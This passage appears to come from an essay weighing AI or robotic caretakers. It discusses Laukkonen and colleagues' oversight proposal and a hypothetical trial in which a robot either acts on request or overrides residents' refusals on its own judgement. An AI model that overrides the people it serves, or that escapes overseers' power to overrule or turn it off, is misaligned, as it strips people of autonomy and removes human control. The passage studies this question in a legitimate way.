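That standard rules out the custodian considered here, however well it cares for people. Laukkonen and colleagues also want many separate centres of oversight, which would restore some of the missing inspectors. Their paper is a proposal and gives no measurements of how people fare under either arrangement. The proposed safeguards would work only if the overseers could still overrule the AI in practice.

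Trials of AI or robotic care could provide some of the missing measurements if they separated help from control. London and Heidari usefully ask whether a system helps someone pursue his own plans. A device that reads labels aloud lets a man with poor sight do his own shopping, while one that orders his food may leave him better fed but with less to decide. A trial could give two groups of residents the same robot, which would act only on request in one group and on its own judgement in the other. Researchers would need to record how often the robot overrode a refusal and who could turn it off, and ask residents how autonomous they felt. For ethical reasons, residents in both groups would still need a way to turn it off, so even a very good trial could not measure the effects of permanently having no way out.
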